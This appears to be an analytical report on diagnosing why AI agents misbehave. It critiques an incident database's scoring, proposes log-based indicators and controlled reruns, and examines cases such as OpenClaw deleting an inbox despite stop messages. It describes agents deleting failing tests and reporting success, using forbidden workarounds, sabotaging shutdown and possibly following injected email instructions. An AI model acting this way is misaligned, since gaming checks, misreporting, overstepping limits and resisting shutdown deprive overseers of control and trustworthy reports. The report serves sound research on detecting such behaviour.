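The default also separates only two groups of explanations. The prompt's definition of misalignment covers both unintended actions and unintended objectives, and its examples include deleting valuable data, disobeying explicit instructions and manipulating tests to pass them. A high score could rule out a misreading or a forgotten instruction, but it could not distinguish using forbidden means from pursuing an unassigned goal, because both fit the definition.

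Even the first separation is unreliable. A misread instruction meets the definition, just as it met the definition of CSET's "specification" value, and only the exclusion of mundane errors keeps such cases out. That exclusion does not always work. According to the paper, Google's coding tool Antigravity misinterpreted an instruction when it wiped a user's drive, yet the event is among the 698.

The title of one of the paper's figures is too strong in calling the total "698 unique real-world AI misalignment incidents". The inclusion criterion is only evidence suggesting misalignment or covertness, so some of the 698 may involve concealment alone, and others may be errors mistaken for misalignment or concealment. A reader who saw the figure without the definitions would conclude that misalignment caused all 698 incidents, which is not claimed elsewhere in the paper.

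### The fields behind the score

The score is one of 15 fields the model fills in for each post, and several of the others are closer to what a cause field needs. The model rates misalignment and covertness separately, each from "none" to "very high". It records the type of evidence (a transcript, a screenshot without a transcript, a link to a shared chat, a description only, something else or nothing). It also marks, yes or no, whether the post contains a chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts) and whether the behavior occurred in an experiment.

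Seven exclusion flags mark common false positives: mundane error, complaints about political bias, jailbreaks or misuse, conspiratorial or anthropomorphizing conversations, promotion or spam, humor, and inappropriate content. The model also rates the harm and novelty of the behavior, lists the AI models and companies involved, and summarizes what happened. It explains its score in two to four sentences, describes the images, and copies out any chat log visible in them.

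With these fields, a user could make distinctions that the score obscures. Someone studying goal-directed behavior could select posts with high misalignment, a full transcript and no flag for mundane error. Someone looking for scheming in the strict sense could require both misalignment and covertness. The paper breaks down the 698 incidents by score but not by these two ratings, so it doesn't report how many meet its own definition of scheming.

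The ratings need more work before anyone relies on them. The prompt defines misalignment and covertness but doesn't describe the steps between "none" and "very high", so one coder's "medium" could be another's "high". The harm scale has detailed descriptions for seven levels, up to global and irrecoverable catastrophe, but the output field accepts only five.

Covertness is also hard to rate when an agent's report is true but incomplete. After the billing agent deletes the failing tests, its report that all tests pass is literally true. Whether leaving out the deletion counts as concealment depends on whether the agent had any reason to think it worth mentioning, and a coder with one screenshot can only guess. A similar doubt affects an incident that the paper lists as strategic deception. A coding agent twice confirmed that it had saved files to disk when it had only kept them in its context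 window, and the user lost the data. The false confirmations would look the same whether the agent was deceiving the user or had lost track of what it had done.

The flag for mundane error can only be true or false, so it doesn't record which error the coder suspects or how likely the coder thinks it is. A misreading and a forgotten instruction are recorded the same way. A coder who thinks there is a 40% chance that the agent forgot the instruction can record that only in the written explanation.

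### How far the coders agreed

To test the scoring, Shaffer Shane and colleagues selected 52 posts. Some showed the behaviors they were looking for, and others matched the search terms but didn't show them. Two expert reviewers scored each post. The consensus score was the average of their two scores, unless those differed by more than two points, in which case the reviewers discussed the post and agreed on a score. Nine language models then scored all 52 posts three times each.

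The researchers measured agreement with a quadratically weighted kappa, a version of kappa for ordered scores in which large disagreements count for much more than small ones:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the coders' scores) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

The two reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.70. Four models had substantial agreement with the human consensus by the usual guidelines (0.61 to 0.80), four had moderate agreement and one had fair agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest, at 0.77. Each model's scores were consistent across the three runs, at 0.81 to 0.98. Averaging the scores of two models did not improve on Opus 4.6 alone.

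These are respectable results for ranking posts, but they are weaker evidence of agreement on whether a post gets a 4 or a 5, the decision that determines the incident count. Quadratic weights give a disagreement between 4 and 5 a penalty of 1, and one between 0 and 9 a penalty of 81. In an extreme hypothetical case, two coders both give 0 to 26 irrelevant posts. On each of 26 relevant posts, one gives a 4 and the other a 5, and each coder gives the 5 half the time. Their average squared difference is 0.5, against 10.375 expected by chance, so the weighted kappa is about 0.95. Yet they disagree on whether each relevant post is an incident, and an ordinary kappa on that yes-or-no question would be −0.33, worse than chance. The real reviewers surely did not disagree this systematically, but a weighted kappa of 0.70 cannot show how often they agreed on whether a post was an incident. That figure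 would be the most useful one for anyone relying on the count, because three quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5.

The comparison between 0.77 and 0.70 also somewhat overstates the model's performance. Averaging two reviewers' scores reduces individual error, so the average is easier to agree with than either reviewer's own scores. The researchers chose Opus 4.6 because it was the best of nine on these same 52 posts, so part of its lead may be luck.

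The 52 selected posts also don't resemble the 183,420 that the model had to score, where incidents are very rare. If the model wrongly gave a 5 or more to one in 500 of those posts, it would produce about 367 false reports, or 41% of the 895. A test with 52 posts is far too small to detect an error rate that low. Reviewers could check this better by scoring a random sample of the 895 without seeing the model's scores and reporting how many they would have kept.

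The paper reports agreement only for the overall score, not for misalignment, covertness, harm, evidence type or the flag for mundane error. Reviewers might agree readily on whether a post contains a transcript but much less on whether an agent's error was mundane, and a kappa for the overall score would hide that difference. Separate figures would be more useful for designing a cause field.

### Malfunction or scheming

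Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that separating scheming from malfunction is perhaps the most fundamental difficulty in interpreting their data. Their example is a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete, which could also describe the billing event. They too consider whether the agent had a conflicting objective, misread something or forgot something. They describe the boundary between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals as inherently blurred, especially for current models, whose abilities are uneven.

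The difficulty is greatest for the most harmful incidents. According to the paper, errors such as misreading instructions or failing to foresee consequences may explain the more severe harms in the data better than scheming does. These harms include deleted databases and a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business. Harm alone is not evidence of a goal, so recording it in a separate field is one of the better parts of the design.

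A model's chain of thought does not always reflect what produced its behavior, so a line about hiding something from the user may not indicate real concealment. The researchers advise more caution with incidents that rest mainly on such text and suggest that future work count them. Their yes-or-no field for chains of thought would give only an upper limit, since a post can contain a chain of thought without the incident depending on it. For example, if the post also shows the deletion command and the false report, the coder could identify the incident without the reasoning.

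They also expect the balance to shift as models improve, because incompetence becomes a less plausible explanation for what a very competent system does. That expectation is reasonable in general, but using it as a coding rule is risky. A coder who assumes that newer models rarely forget would give those models' deletions higher scores on the same evidence, and the database would then show a rise in scheming caused by the assumption.

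Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while the number of posts that passed the first screening grew 1.7-fold. The researchers name several possible causes: more capable models, wider use of agents, changes in what people report, and a greater tendency to misbehave. They cannot separate these without knowing how many sessions went normally. The design of the score adds to the uncertainty because the count would also rise if users merely included more of the session in their screenshots, which would move posts from 4 to 5 with no change in how the agents behaved.

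The observatory continued after the paper, apparently with much the same method. In August 2026, The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) still described it as relying on user reports from X, and Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) defined an incident as the paper had, as clear evidence suggesting scheming or related behavior. Arab 48's *تزايد حوادث فقدان السيطرة على أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) adds that a growing share of the observatory's incidents are at the more serious levels, particularly for deception and conflict with users' intentions. If that finding comes from the separate ratings for covertness and misalignment, it depends on fields for which the paper reported no agreement test.

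## Indicators that can be read from a log or transcript

Coders would probably agree more often if they checked small facts in a log instead of rating misalignment or covertness as a whole. An indicator is an observable feature of an event that is more likely under one explanation than under another. If the developer of the billing program kept the session log, a coder can look for five indicators in it without access to the model.

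### Coding rules for five indicators

Each indicator takes one of three values. "Yes" means that the log contains the behavior. "No" means that the agent had the chance to do it but did something else. "Not visible" means that the evidence is missing or the situation never arose. For instance, nothing blocked the billing agent when it deleted the eleven files, so its log can't show whether a refusal would have stopped it. Entering "no" for finding another route would wrongly suggest that the agent was refused and gave up.

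One of the rules below mentions compaction, the automatic summarizing of older messages when a session no longer fits in the model's context window.

| Indicator | Yes | No | Not visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues after a repeated instruction | The model receives the repeated or reworded instruction, and the agent then starts another action that it forbids | The agent stops, changes course or asks | Nobody repeated the instruction, or the log doesn't show when the model received it |
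| Serves a proxy | The action improves a measure named in the instructions, the tool output or the agent's own text, and does nothing for the assigned task | The action advances the assigned task, or improves no such measure | The log lacks the state of the measure or of the task |
| Finds another route | After a refusal or error, the agent tries a different way to get the same result | The agent stops, reports the obstacle or turns to other work | Nothing blocked the agent, or the log omits failed actions |
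| Breaks a rule it has just restated | The agent states the rule, then breaks it with no compaction in between | The agent states the rule and keeps it | The agent never states the rule, or part of the log is missing |
| Conceals what it did | The agent gives a false account of an action, removes the traces, or leaves the action out when asked about it | The agent reports the action accurately | The log lacks the action or the agent's account of it |

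If an agent continues after an instruction is repeated, that is evidence mainly against forgetting, because the agent has just been given the instruction again. It is evidence against a misreading only if the new wording removes the ambiguity. "Keep the files in the subfolders too" would do that for the billing agent, but a second "keep every file in tests" would not. An agent can look just as defiant when the software is still holding the new message in a queue, or when a command that began earlier is still deleting files. The rule therefore counts only actions that the agent starts after the model has received the message.

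If an action serves a proxy, misreading and forgetting are less likely explanations, because neither explains why the agent deleted some files and left others. If the subfolder held sixty tests and the agent deleted exactly the eleven that failed, its choice matched the test report. An agent that merely thought the subfolder was unprotected would more likely have deleted some passing tests too. This is also the only one of the five indicators that helps separate an unassigned goal from forbidden means. If the program would have built with the files in place, deleting them did nothing for the repair, which suggests an unassigned goal. However, an agent that wrongly believed the failing tests were obsolete would delete the same eleven files. Almost any action improves some measure in hindsight, so the coder has to point to a measure that appears in the log.

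If an agent is refused and finds another way to do the same thing, that is evidence against a slip, such as deleting from the wrong folder. It is weaker evidence against forgetting, because an agent that has lost the rule may treat the refusal as a technical fault and work around it like any other error. Getting around "file in use" is ordinary troubleshooting, but a workaround is harder to explain that way when the message was "the owner has protected these files".

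In the Loss of Control Observatory's highest-scoring incident, an agent published an attack on a software maintainer after he rejected its code. This agent, too, took another route to a result that someone had refused it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues add that its owner later released its standing instructions, which did not explicitly call for such behavior. The instructions are therefore a less likely cause, but they can't be ruled out.

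When an agent breaks a rule it has just restated, the restatement is the most direct evidence that it had not forgotten the rule. It can also reveal a misreading, because wording such as "keep the top-level files in tests" shows how the agent understood the instruction. But an agent can repeat a rule correctly and not notice that an action falls under it. For example, the billing agent might run a cleanup script without checking which folders the script empties.

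Concealment is evidence against any explanation in which the agent thought the deletion was allowed, because it would then have had nothing to hide. The coder records concealment only if the agent gave a false account, removed traces or left something out when answering a question, so reporting only "all tests pass" does not qualify. If the developer asked for a list of changed files and the agent left out the eleven, the coder would enter "yes". But an agent that had lost track of its own actions could produce the same list, so the coder should check whether the deletion was still in the context window when the agent answered.

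### The OpenClaw email deletions

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to services such as email. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted that her agent was deleting her inbox and that she couldn't stop it from her phone. *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts when she asked it to check one more inbox. In her message to the agent, quoted by Willison (2026), she asked what it would archive or delete there and ended with "don't action until I tell you to".

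The agent started deleting anyway. Willison describes screenshots in which it runs commands with comments such as "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:00 pm, Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. In the end she had to run to her computer and kill the processes.

Yue wrote that the agent lost her original instruction during compaction. She said the same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. According to Tom's Hardware, text in the agent's memory file effectively survives compaction, but Yue had given her instruction only in the chat.

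A lost instruction could well explain why the deletions began. The weeks of success suggest the agent could follow the instruction while it still had access to it. A summary that kept "archive or delete" but dropped the need for approval would also have left the agent with a task much like the one it was doing in the other accounts. A coder would need the summary to confirm this, and it is not in the screenshots.

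The deletions continued either because the agent overrode the stop messages or because the model didn't receive them in time to act on them. Losing an earlier instruction doesn't explain why they continued, because "Do not do that" forbids the deletions by itself.

Late delivery is quite plausible given how the software works. OpenClaw's help page *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists settings under which a message sent during a run reaches the model at its next step, waits until the run ends, or aborts the run. If Yue's agent was holding messages until the run ended, hers could not have had any effect before she killed the processes. Even a message passed on at the next step does not abort a tool that is already running, according to OpenClaw's documentation on queued messages. A single command looping through the inbox could therefore have kept running through all three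 stop messages.

Willison's description mentions no reply to Yue's question at 6:00 either. That fits a queue somewhat better than defiance, because an agent overriding her orders could still have answered. The software's default setting has changed between versions, so only the settings and log on her machine could show which explanation is correct.

Some stop phrases abort a run directly, whatever the model would have done. PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* (2026) quotes a reply telling Yue that a plain "stop" would have worked, but her screenshots don't show her sending that word alone. The release notes from OpenClaw (2026) for a test version numbered for the day after her post add "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list of stop phrases. The software therefore probably treated at least two of her three messages as ordinary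 text. Recognizing those phrases would have ended the run whether the cause was a capability failure or goal-directed behavior, so the fix is useful but doesn't show which it was.

Yue also told a user on X that she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files but may have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A leftover instruction would have given the agent conflicting orders, making its configuration part of the cause.

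A coder working from the public evidence could enter few firm values for this case:

| Indicator | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Continues after a repeated instruction | Not visible | The screenshots don't show when the model received Yue's messages |
| Serves a proxy | Yes, but weak | The agent's comments name an outcome, no old email left, that a request for suggestions did not call for, but a faulty summary could have produced the same comments |
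| Finds another route | Not visible | The screenshots show no command that failed or met a refusal |
| Breaks a rule it has just restated | Not visible | The agent doesn't restate the rule while it is deleting |
| Conceals what it did | No | The agent posted its commands in the chat as it ran them |

PC Gamer notes that the episode might not be real, and nobody can rule that out from screenshots alone. If it is real, forgetting is a good explanation for the first deletions, but the public evidence doesn't show why the agent continued. A record that lists a single cause for the whole event would hide that difference.

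### Whether the authorized objective still governs the agent

The coder has to decide what outcome an action served to code the proxy indicator. In *Position*, a July 2026 paper on agent security, Siu, He and colleagues make the related argument that a command's content can't show whether it is a security violation. One of them constructed a plausible situation for each of the 45 attacker tasks in two security benchmarks in which a user would legitimately ask for the same thing. For example, someone who transfers $30,000 in installments of under $10,000 might be a thief, or might be moving a down payment within a daily limit.

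Siu and colleagues propose checking four properties at every step. The command must come from an authorized source, the agent's overall objective must be authorized (Task Alignment), each action must serve that objective (Action Alignment), and information must stay within its permitted boundaries.

In one example from Siu and colleagues, an engineer asks a coding agent to fix a storage overflow, and the agent deletes the production database. If the agent is still trying to free up space, its objective is authorized, but the deletion goes beyond what that objective permits. Siu and colleagues class this misuse of a capability within the task as a violation of Action Alignment. If the agent had drifted to an objective that nobody authorized, the same command would violate Task Alignment. They draw this contrast explicitly with a shopping agent that buys an expensive blender. The purchase violates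 Action Alignment if the agent is still ordering groceries within a budget, and Task Alignment if it has abandoned the groceries for general shopping.

For the billing event, this test separates the agent that wants a clean test report from the other three. An agent that misread, forgot or overrode the instruction was still trying to repair the program, so its deletion would violate Action Alignment. An agent working toward a clean report would violate Task Alignment. A coder could also check whether the instruction was still in view, which separates the agent that forgot it from the one that overrode it.

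The coder has to know which objective the agent was pursuing, and that is usually the point in dispute. Siu and colleagues can specify the objective because they wrote the examples. With a real log, a coder has to infer it from the surrounding actions, such as whether the billing agent returned to the repair after deleting the files. If the agent stopped as soon as the tests passed, its objective is more likely to have been a clean report, although an agent that believed the program was finished would stop there too.

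An agent can also violate Task Alignment without having chosen its new objective or retained the old one. Yue authorized only suggestions, and her agent began clearing the inbox, so its objective was unauthorized even if compaction was the only cause. Siu and colleagues place accidental task drift and the pursuit of self-generated goals under the same property because checking whether an authenticated source authorized the objective can catch both. That grouping is sensible for a security control, but in a cause field it would put a memory fault and an unassigned goal under one label. "Unauthorized objective" should therefore describe what the agent did and leave the cause open.

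The requirement for an authorized source is a useful check before a coder uses any of the five indicators. An agent that reads email can follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a message. It might then persist, find other routes and work toward an outcome that no authorized person assigned, all because of the attacker's instructions. A coder should therefore search everything the agent read for instructions that match what it did.

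### HiL-Bench's failure codes

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki et al., 2026) tested whether agents ask for help when their instructions are incomplete. Each of its 300 database and software tasks contained several gaps, such as a missing value or two contradictory requirements. The agent couldn't reliably guess how to resolve them but could ask a simulated human. The researchers classified by cause more than 3,600 failure traces, the step-by-step logs of unsuccessful runs.

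Each failure has two codes, one for where it occurred (tool use, logic or alignment) and one for its form. "Alignment" covers failures in which the agent pursues the wrong objective or invents information to complete the task. The table divides the 192 alignment failures of four models on the database tasks into four forms. The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages and include runs with and without the option to ask for help.

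| Form of alignment failure | What the agent does | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Redefines the goal from the start | 118 |
| Self-assessment | Submits its work despite explicit evidence that it is wrong | 58 |
| Accuracy | Invents something to fill a gap in the information | 10 |
| Completion | Deliberately cuts the scope or games the evaluation | 6 |

Strategy failures, the most common form, are mostly a poor guide to goal-directed behavior. In the paper's example, a user asks for mentorship badges, and the agent drops the word "mentorship" and searches for any badge without recognizing the deviation. Under the definitions used for the billing event, this misreading is a capability failure. Completion failures are the closest to deleting tests for a clean report. In the paper's example, an agent changes failing tests instead of fixing the code. Completion failures account for six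 of the 192 failures, or about 3%. Treating the whole alignment category as a count of agents with their own goals would therefore greatly overstate how often the coder found one.

The self-assessment code is more useful for incident records because it depends largely on evidence that the work was wrong and a later decision to submit it, both of which a coder can find in a log. It does not show why the agent submitted the work, which might have been to appear finished or because it had no other way to end the session.

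A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, assigned the codes. It agreed with itself very closely across repeated runs (kappa 0.928), but a coder that wrongly put every dropped word under alignment would also agree with itself perfectly. The researchers reviewed random samples by hand and refined the definitions until they saw no systematic disagreement with the model's codes, but they report no kappa for agreement between people and the model.

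A different part of the benchmark was checked more rigorously. A second language model plays the human who answers questions, and it decides whether each question addresses one of the gaps. Two people independently labeled a set of questions, and a third resolved their disagreements. By those labels, 97% of the questions the model accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones. A similar test of the failure codes, with separate results for alignment, would show whether people can tell a redefined goal from a misunderstood one.

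### Reasoning text and later admissions

Many logs include a chain of thought, but experiments have shown that this text can misstate what led to the behavior, so it isn't always a reliable guide to the agent's motive. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that it can draw on what agents do, so it would still work if chains of thought stopped being reliable.

The text is better evidence of what information the model had than of why it acted. If the billing agent writes that the eleven files contain failing tests and that the developer wants them kept, it had both facts, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation for the deletion. If it then writes "I will delete them to get a clean report", that is weaker evidence, because the stated reason may not be the real one. A coder could check that reason against the agent's actions, for example by looking at whether it kept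 every test that passed.

A missing statement is even weaker evidence, as the HiL-Bench traces show. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model tested that said outright that a task was infeasible before submitting an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues read all the software traces with the self-assessment code and found no such statement, although agents had submitted work despite evidence of failure. GPT-5.3 Codex, for example, resubmitted immediately after a prompt to reconsider. A coder who looked only for an explicit statement would have missed all of those software cases.

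The counts behind such comparisons can also be small. Trinh and colleagues report that when Claude could not ask for help on database tasks, 45% of its alignment failures (nine of 20 traces) involved submitting work despite having evidence that it was wrong. When Claude could ask, the count was eight of 20, so having no one to ask is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

An agent's later admission is also hard to interpret, because the agent writes it after the event and often in answer to a leading question. After Yue stopped the deletions, she reminded her agent that she had told it not to act without approval and asked whether it remembered. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes its reply: "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Taken literally, the reply contradicts her explanation that compaction had removed the instruction.

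However, the reply is poor evidence against her account. Her question contained the rule, so the agent could agree that it remembered the rule even if the rule was missing from its context window during the deletions. It may also have reread the earlier messages after she killed the processes. The other details in its apology, such as the hundreds of emails and the missing approval, could have come from her question or from a record of its actions, so they don't show what was in the context window when it ran the commands.

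A neutral question would be somewhat more informative. Yue could have asked what instructions the agent had about that inbox when the deletions began, without stating the rule herself. Even then, a coder should give weight only to the parts of the answer they can confirm in the log, such as the text of the compacted summary.

The agent said in its apology that it had now written the need for approval into its memory file as a hard rule, which can be checked against earlier copies of the file. If those copies lack the rule, the instruction had no protection from compaction. That would be stronger evidence for Yue's explanation than the agent's claim to remember the instruction is against it.

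## Indicators that require running the system again

A log records a single run. If the billing agent deleted the eleven failing tests and kept the rest, its log can't show whether it would have deleted a different eleven if those had failed instead. Someone with the program, the instruction and the same model can find out with a rerun. A rerun repeats the conditions of the event, either unchanged or with one change, to see whether the behavior recurs.

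Finding out which explanation is right is usually harder than thinking of explanations to test. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) described odd model behaviors to a language model without mentioning the causes that earlier work had found. One example was a model that answered an English prompt in Russian because of malformed training data. For every behavior, the known cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. *Model Incrimination* uses a model's chain of thought to collect possible causes, then changes the environment to test them.

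### What each explanation predicts

An investigator first repeats the billing session unchanged to learn how often the deletion happens, then changes one thing at a time. The table gives the most likely result of each change under each of the four explanations. As before, "forbidden means" refers to the case where the program won't build while the eleven files exist.

| Change | Misread instruction | Forgotten instruction | Forbidden means | Unassigned goal (a clean report) |
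|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the instruction word for word just before the deletion | Still deletes | Stops | Still deletes | Still deletes |
| Name the subfolders in the opening instruction | Stops | Still deletes | Still deletes | Still deletes |
| Say in the opening instruction that keeping the files matters more than finishing | Still deletes | Still deletes | Stops, or deletes less often | May delete less often |
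| Let the program build with the files in place | May stop | May stop | Stops | Still deletes |
| Make eleven different tests fail | Same files | Same files | Same files | The newly failing files |
| Count a missing test as a failure, and tell the agent | Still deletes | Still deletes | Still deletes | Stops, or tries another way |
| Ask the model in a separate session what the instruction covers | Leaves out the subfolders | Includes them | Includes them | Includes them |

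No single row separates all four explanations, and some results are ambiguous. Repeating the instruction restores it to the context window, but it also adds emphasis, which might persuade an agent that had been overriding it. *Why did my model do that?*, a series of investigations of open-weights models, identifies the difficulty of knowing what a change has changed as the method's main caveat. The investigator could check by inserting an unrelated message of the same length at the same point, or by repeating the instruction near the start, when the original was still in the context window.

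### The agent test

The row about missing tests applies a definition of agency from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). The paper defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is very good at stopping water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

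In one published example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. Watching the mouse choose right doesn't show whether it is after the cheese or just has a habit of going right. If someone swaps the odds for the cheese, going left becomes the better choice, so a mouse that is after the cheese should start going left, while a mouse with the habit would keep going right.

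In a rerun, the agent has to know about the changed scoring, just as the mouse has to know about the swap. If the billing agent never learns that the report now counts missing tests as failures, it will delete the tests whatever its goal is. An investigator who changes the scoring should therefore check in the log that the model received the new rule before it deleted the tests.

Kenton and colleagues also note that the answer depends on what counts as the system. A thermostat does not adapt when someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat together with its design process passes the test. They say that most policies learned by reinforcement learning also pass only when the training process is included, because the policies stay fixed once training ends. A language model's weights are normally fixed during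 a session too, but the model can read that something has changed. If the agent keeps deleting failing tests when this spoils the report, it was not pursuing a clean report in that session, although training that rewarded clean reports could still have given it the habit. A coder should therefore enter "did not adapt to the new scoring" rather than "no goal".

Later work applies similar counterfactuals to a single recorded event. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) uses the example of a traffic accident, with questions such as "What if the car had driven slower?" A version in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) computes agency, which is roughly how much the system could affect the outcome, and an intention quotient, which is roughly how far it acted to bring the outcome about. If agency is high enough, a quotient above an upper threshold is evidence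 of intentional behavior, and one below a lower threshold is evidence against it. If the quotient falls between the thresholds, the case is undecided and the method generates more counterfactual scenarios.

These calculations need a mathematical model of the environment, which nobody has for a three-hour coding session. But two features would work in an incident record. "Undecided" counts as a result, and the investigator sets the number of extra scenarios in advance, so they can't stop as soon as the results look convincing.

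### Moving or removing the proxy

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun to find out which goal their agent was pursuing. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026) argues for investigating suspicious model behavior in this way and describes a comparable test on a coding task. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weights model, had to add an automatic check to a software library and commit a file, but errors already in the library blocked the commit. The model could either fix all the errors or use a workaround, which its instructions did not allow. It used a workaround in 13% of runs. Its chain of thought often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

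If the model was avoiding effort, it should take the workaround less often when there are fewer errors to fix. The investigators reduced the number of errors, and the model's use of the workaround fell smoothly. To test whether the model had misunderstood the task, they also asked it in the third person what should be done. It never answered that the errors should stay, which makes a misunderstanding unlikely. These results are good evidence because the two explanations predicted different outcomes and the investigators tested both.

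The investigators had less success finding out whether the model knew its developer would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see and expected it to limit the reviewer's view more often after a workaround, but it didn't. They treat this as weak evidence of innocence, since the model may have suspected a test or found the choice confusing.

Some behaviors have several causes at once. In one environment from *Why did my model do that?*, Kimi K2.5 had to improve a funding email and found a legal file showing that the company's main client used its product to monitor ethnic minorities in Myanmar. The model disclosed this to investors in 65% of runs. Replacing the surveillance material with mundane content reduced the rate to zero, so the file triggered the disclosures. But removing only the ethical content left the rate at 35%, and it fell to about 3% only when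 the investigators removed several factors together. Some factors had no visible effect until stronger ones were gone.

If a change fails to stop the billing agent's deletion, that doesn't rule out the cause it was meant to test. If the agent both forgot the instruction and wanted a clean report, restoring the instruction alone might have little effect. A schema should record how often the deletion occurs after each change and after combinations of changes, instead of one verdict on whether the rerun confirmed the cause.

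### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Repeating a session unchanged also shows whether it goes wrong in the same way each time. Hägele and colleagues measure this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

For a set of questions, error-incoherence is the total variance divided by the total error. A value of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and 1 means its errors have no consistent part.

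The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, on safety questions and, for some of the models, on repairs to real software. Among runs of the same question or repair, those with more reasoning or more actions than the median had less consistent errors, with little difference in accuracy. The link between long runs and inconsistent errors was therefore not only due to harder questions taking longer. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were equally or less consistent, though the trend was noisy.

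Suppose an investigator runs the billing session 20 times. The folder holds 55 files, and the agent deletes 11 of them in every run. Each file scores 1 if the agent deleted it and 0 if it kept it, and the right score is always 0. The table compares two ways this could turn out, with values averaged over the files.

| | Same eleven files in every run | Each of the 55 files in four of the 20 runs |
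|---|---|---|
| Error | 11/55 = 0.20 | 4/20 = 0.20 |
| Bias² | 0.20 | 0.2² = 0.04 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.80 |

A coder who recorded only that the deletion recurred in 20 of 20 runs would miss the difference. Hägele and colleagues avoid this in the software tasks by recording which tests each run's code passes.

The first result, an error-incoherence of 0, doesn't establish that the agent had a goal, because an agent that misread "tests" the same way every time could also score 0. Hägele and colleagues come close to reading the first result as a goal and the second as an accident when they equate errors dominated by bias with consistent pursuit of the wrong objective. Further repetitions can't distinguish a goal from a consistent misreading. Rerunning the task with eleven different tests failing could, because deletions caused by the misreading should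 stay the same, while deletions that serve the report should shift to the newly failing tests.

Goal-directed behavior can also look erratic. An agent trying to produce a clean report might use a different method in each run. An investigator who compared only which files it deleted would see no pattern, even though every run ended with a clean report and a broken program. Varied actions that keep producing the same unrequested outcome are better evidence of a goal than 20 identical deletions, so investigators should measure the consistency of actions and outcomes separately.

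Hägele and colleagues' general finding is also weak evidence about this incident. They believe the training objectives for their tasks matched what people wanted, and they worry that where the two differ, errors from the wrong objective would come to dominate as models improve. The two differ when the objective is to pass tests but people want a working program.

### The dispute over shutdown resistance

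The best public example of rival groups retesting the same behavior is models resisting shutdown. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a series of simple math problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. In these first experiments at Palisade Research, a safety research group, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Some models still sabotaged it when explicitly told to allow it. Critics replied that this instruction conflicted with the instruction to finish the problems.

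Palisade then tried four clearer wordings of the instruction. These reduced sabotage but did not end it. OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task". Telling the models that they would never run again increased sabotage in every model tested, which might suggest a wish to survive, but Palisade was cautious about this result because the warning was unrealistic.

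Researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar environment. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied, with 1,000 runs per condition:

| Condition | Complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
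| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

In 500 runs each, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions. Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive, but did not rule out a mild preference for survival. Palisade's clarified wordings worked less well than Google DeepMind's, even in Google DeepMind's environment. A commenter on Palisade's post got similarly low rates of resistance by describing the task as a scoring rule that rewarded allowing the shutdown. With that prompt, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown in 100 runs each and codex-mini did so once, although the commenter had refined the wording on two of these models.

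Palisade's later results are harder to interpret. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, stricter instructions mostly reduced resistance, but Grok 4's rose from 93% to 97%, and the researchers said that survival behavior and ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation". *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), which is skeptical of the evidence for widespread resistance, reports a resistance rate for Grok 4 of 67% after one clarification and 2% after an instruction that put shutdown above everything else. The 97% and 2% figures can't come from the same condition. The position of the instruction may explain the difference, since Schlatter and colleagues found that moving it from the user's message to the system prompt made sabotage more common.

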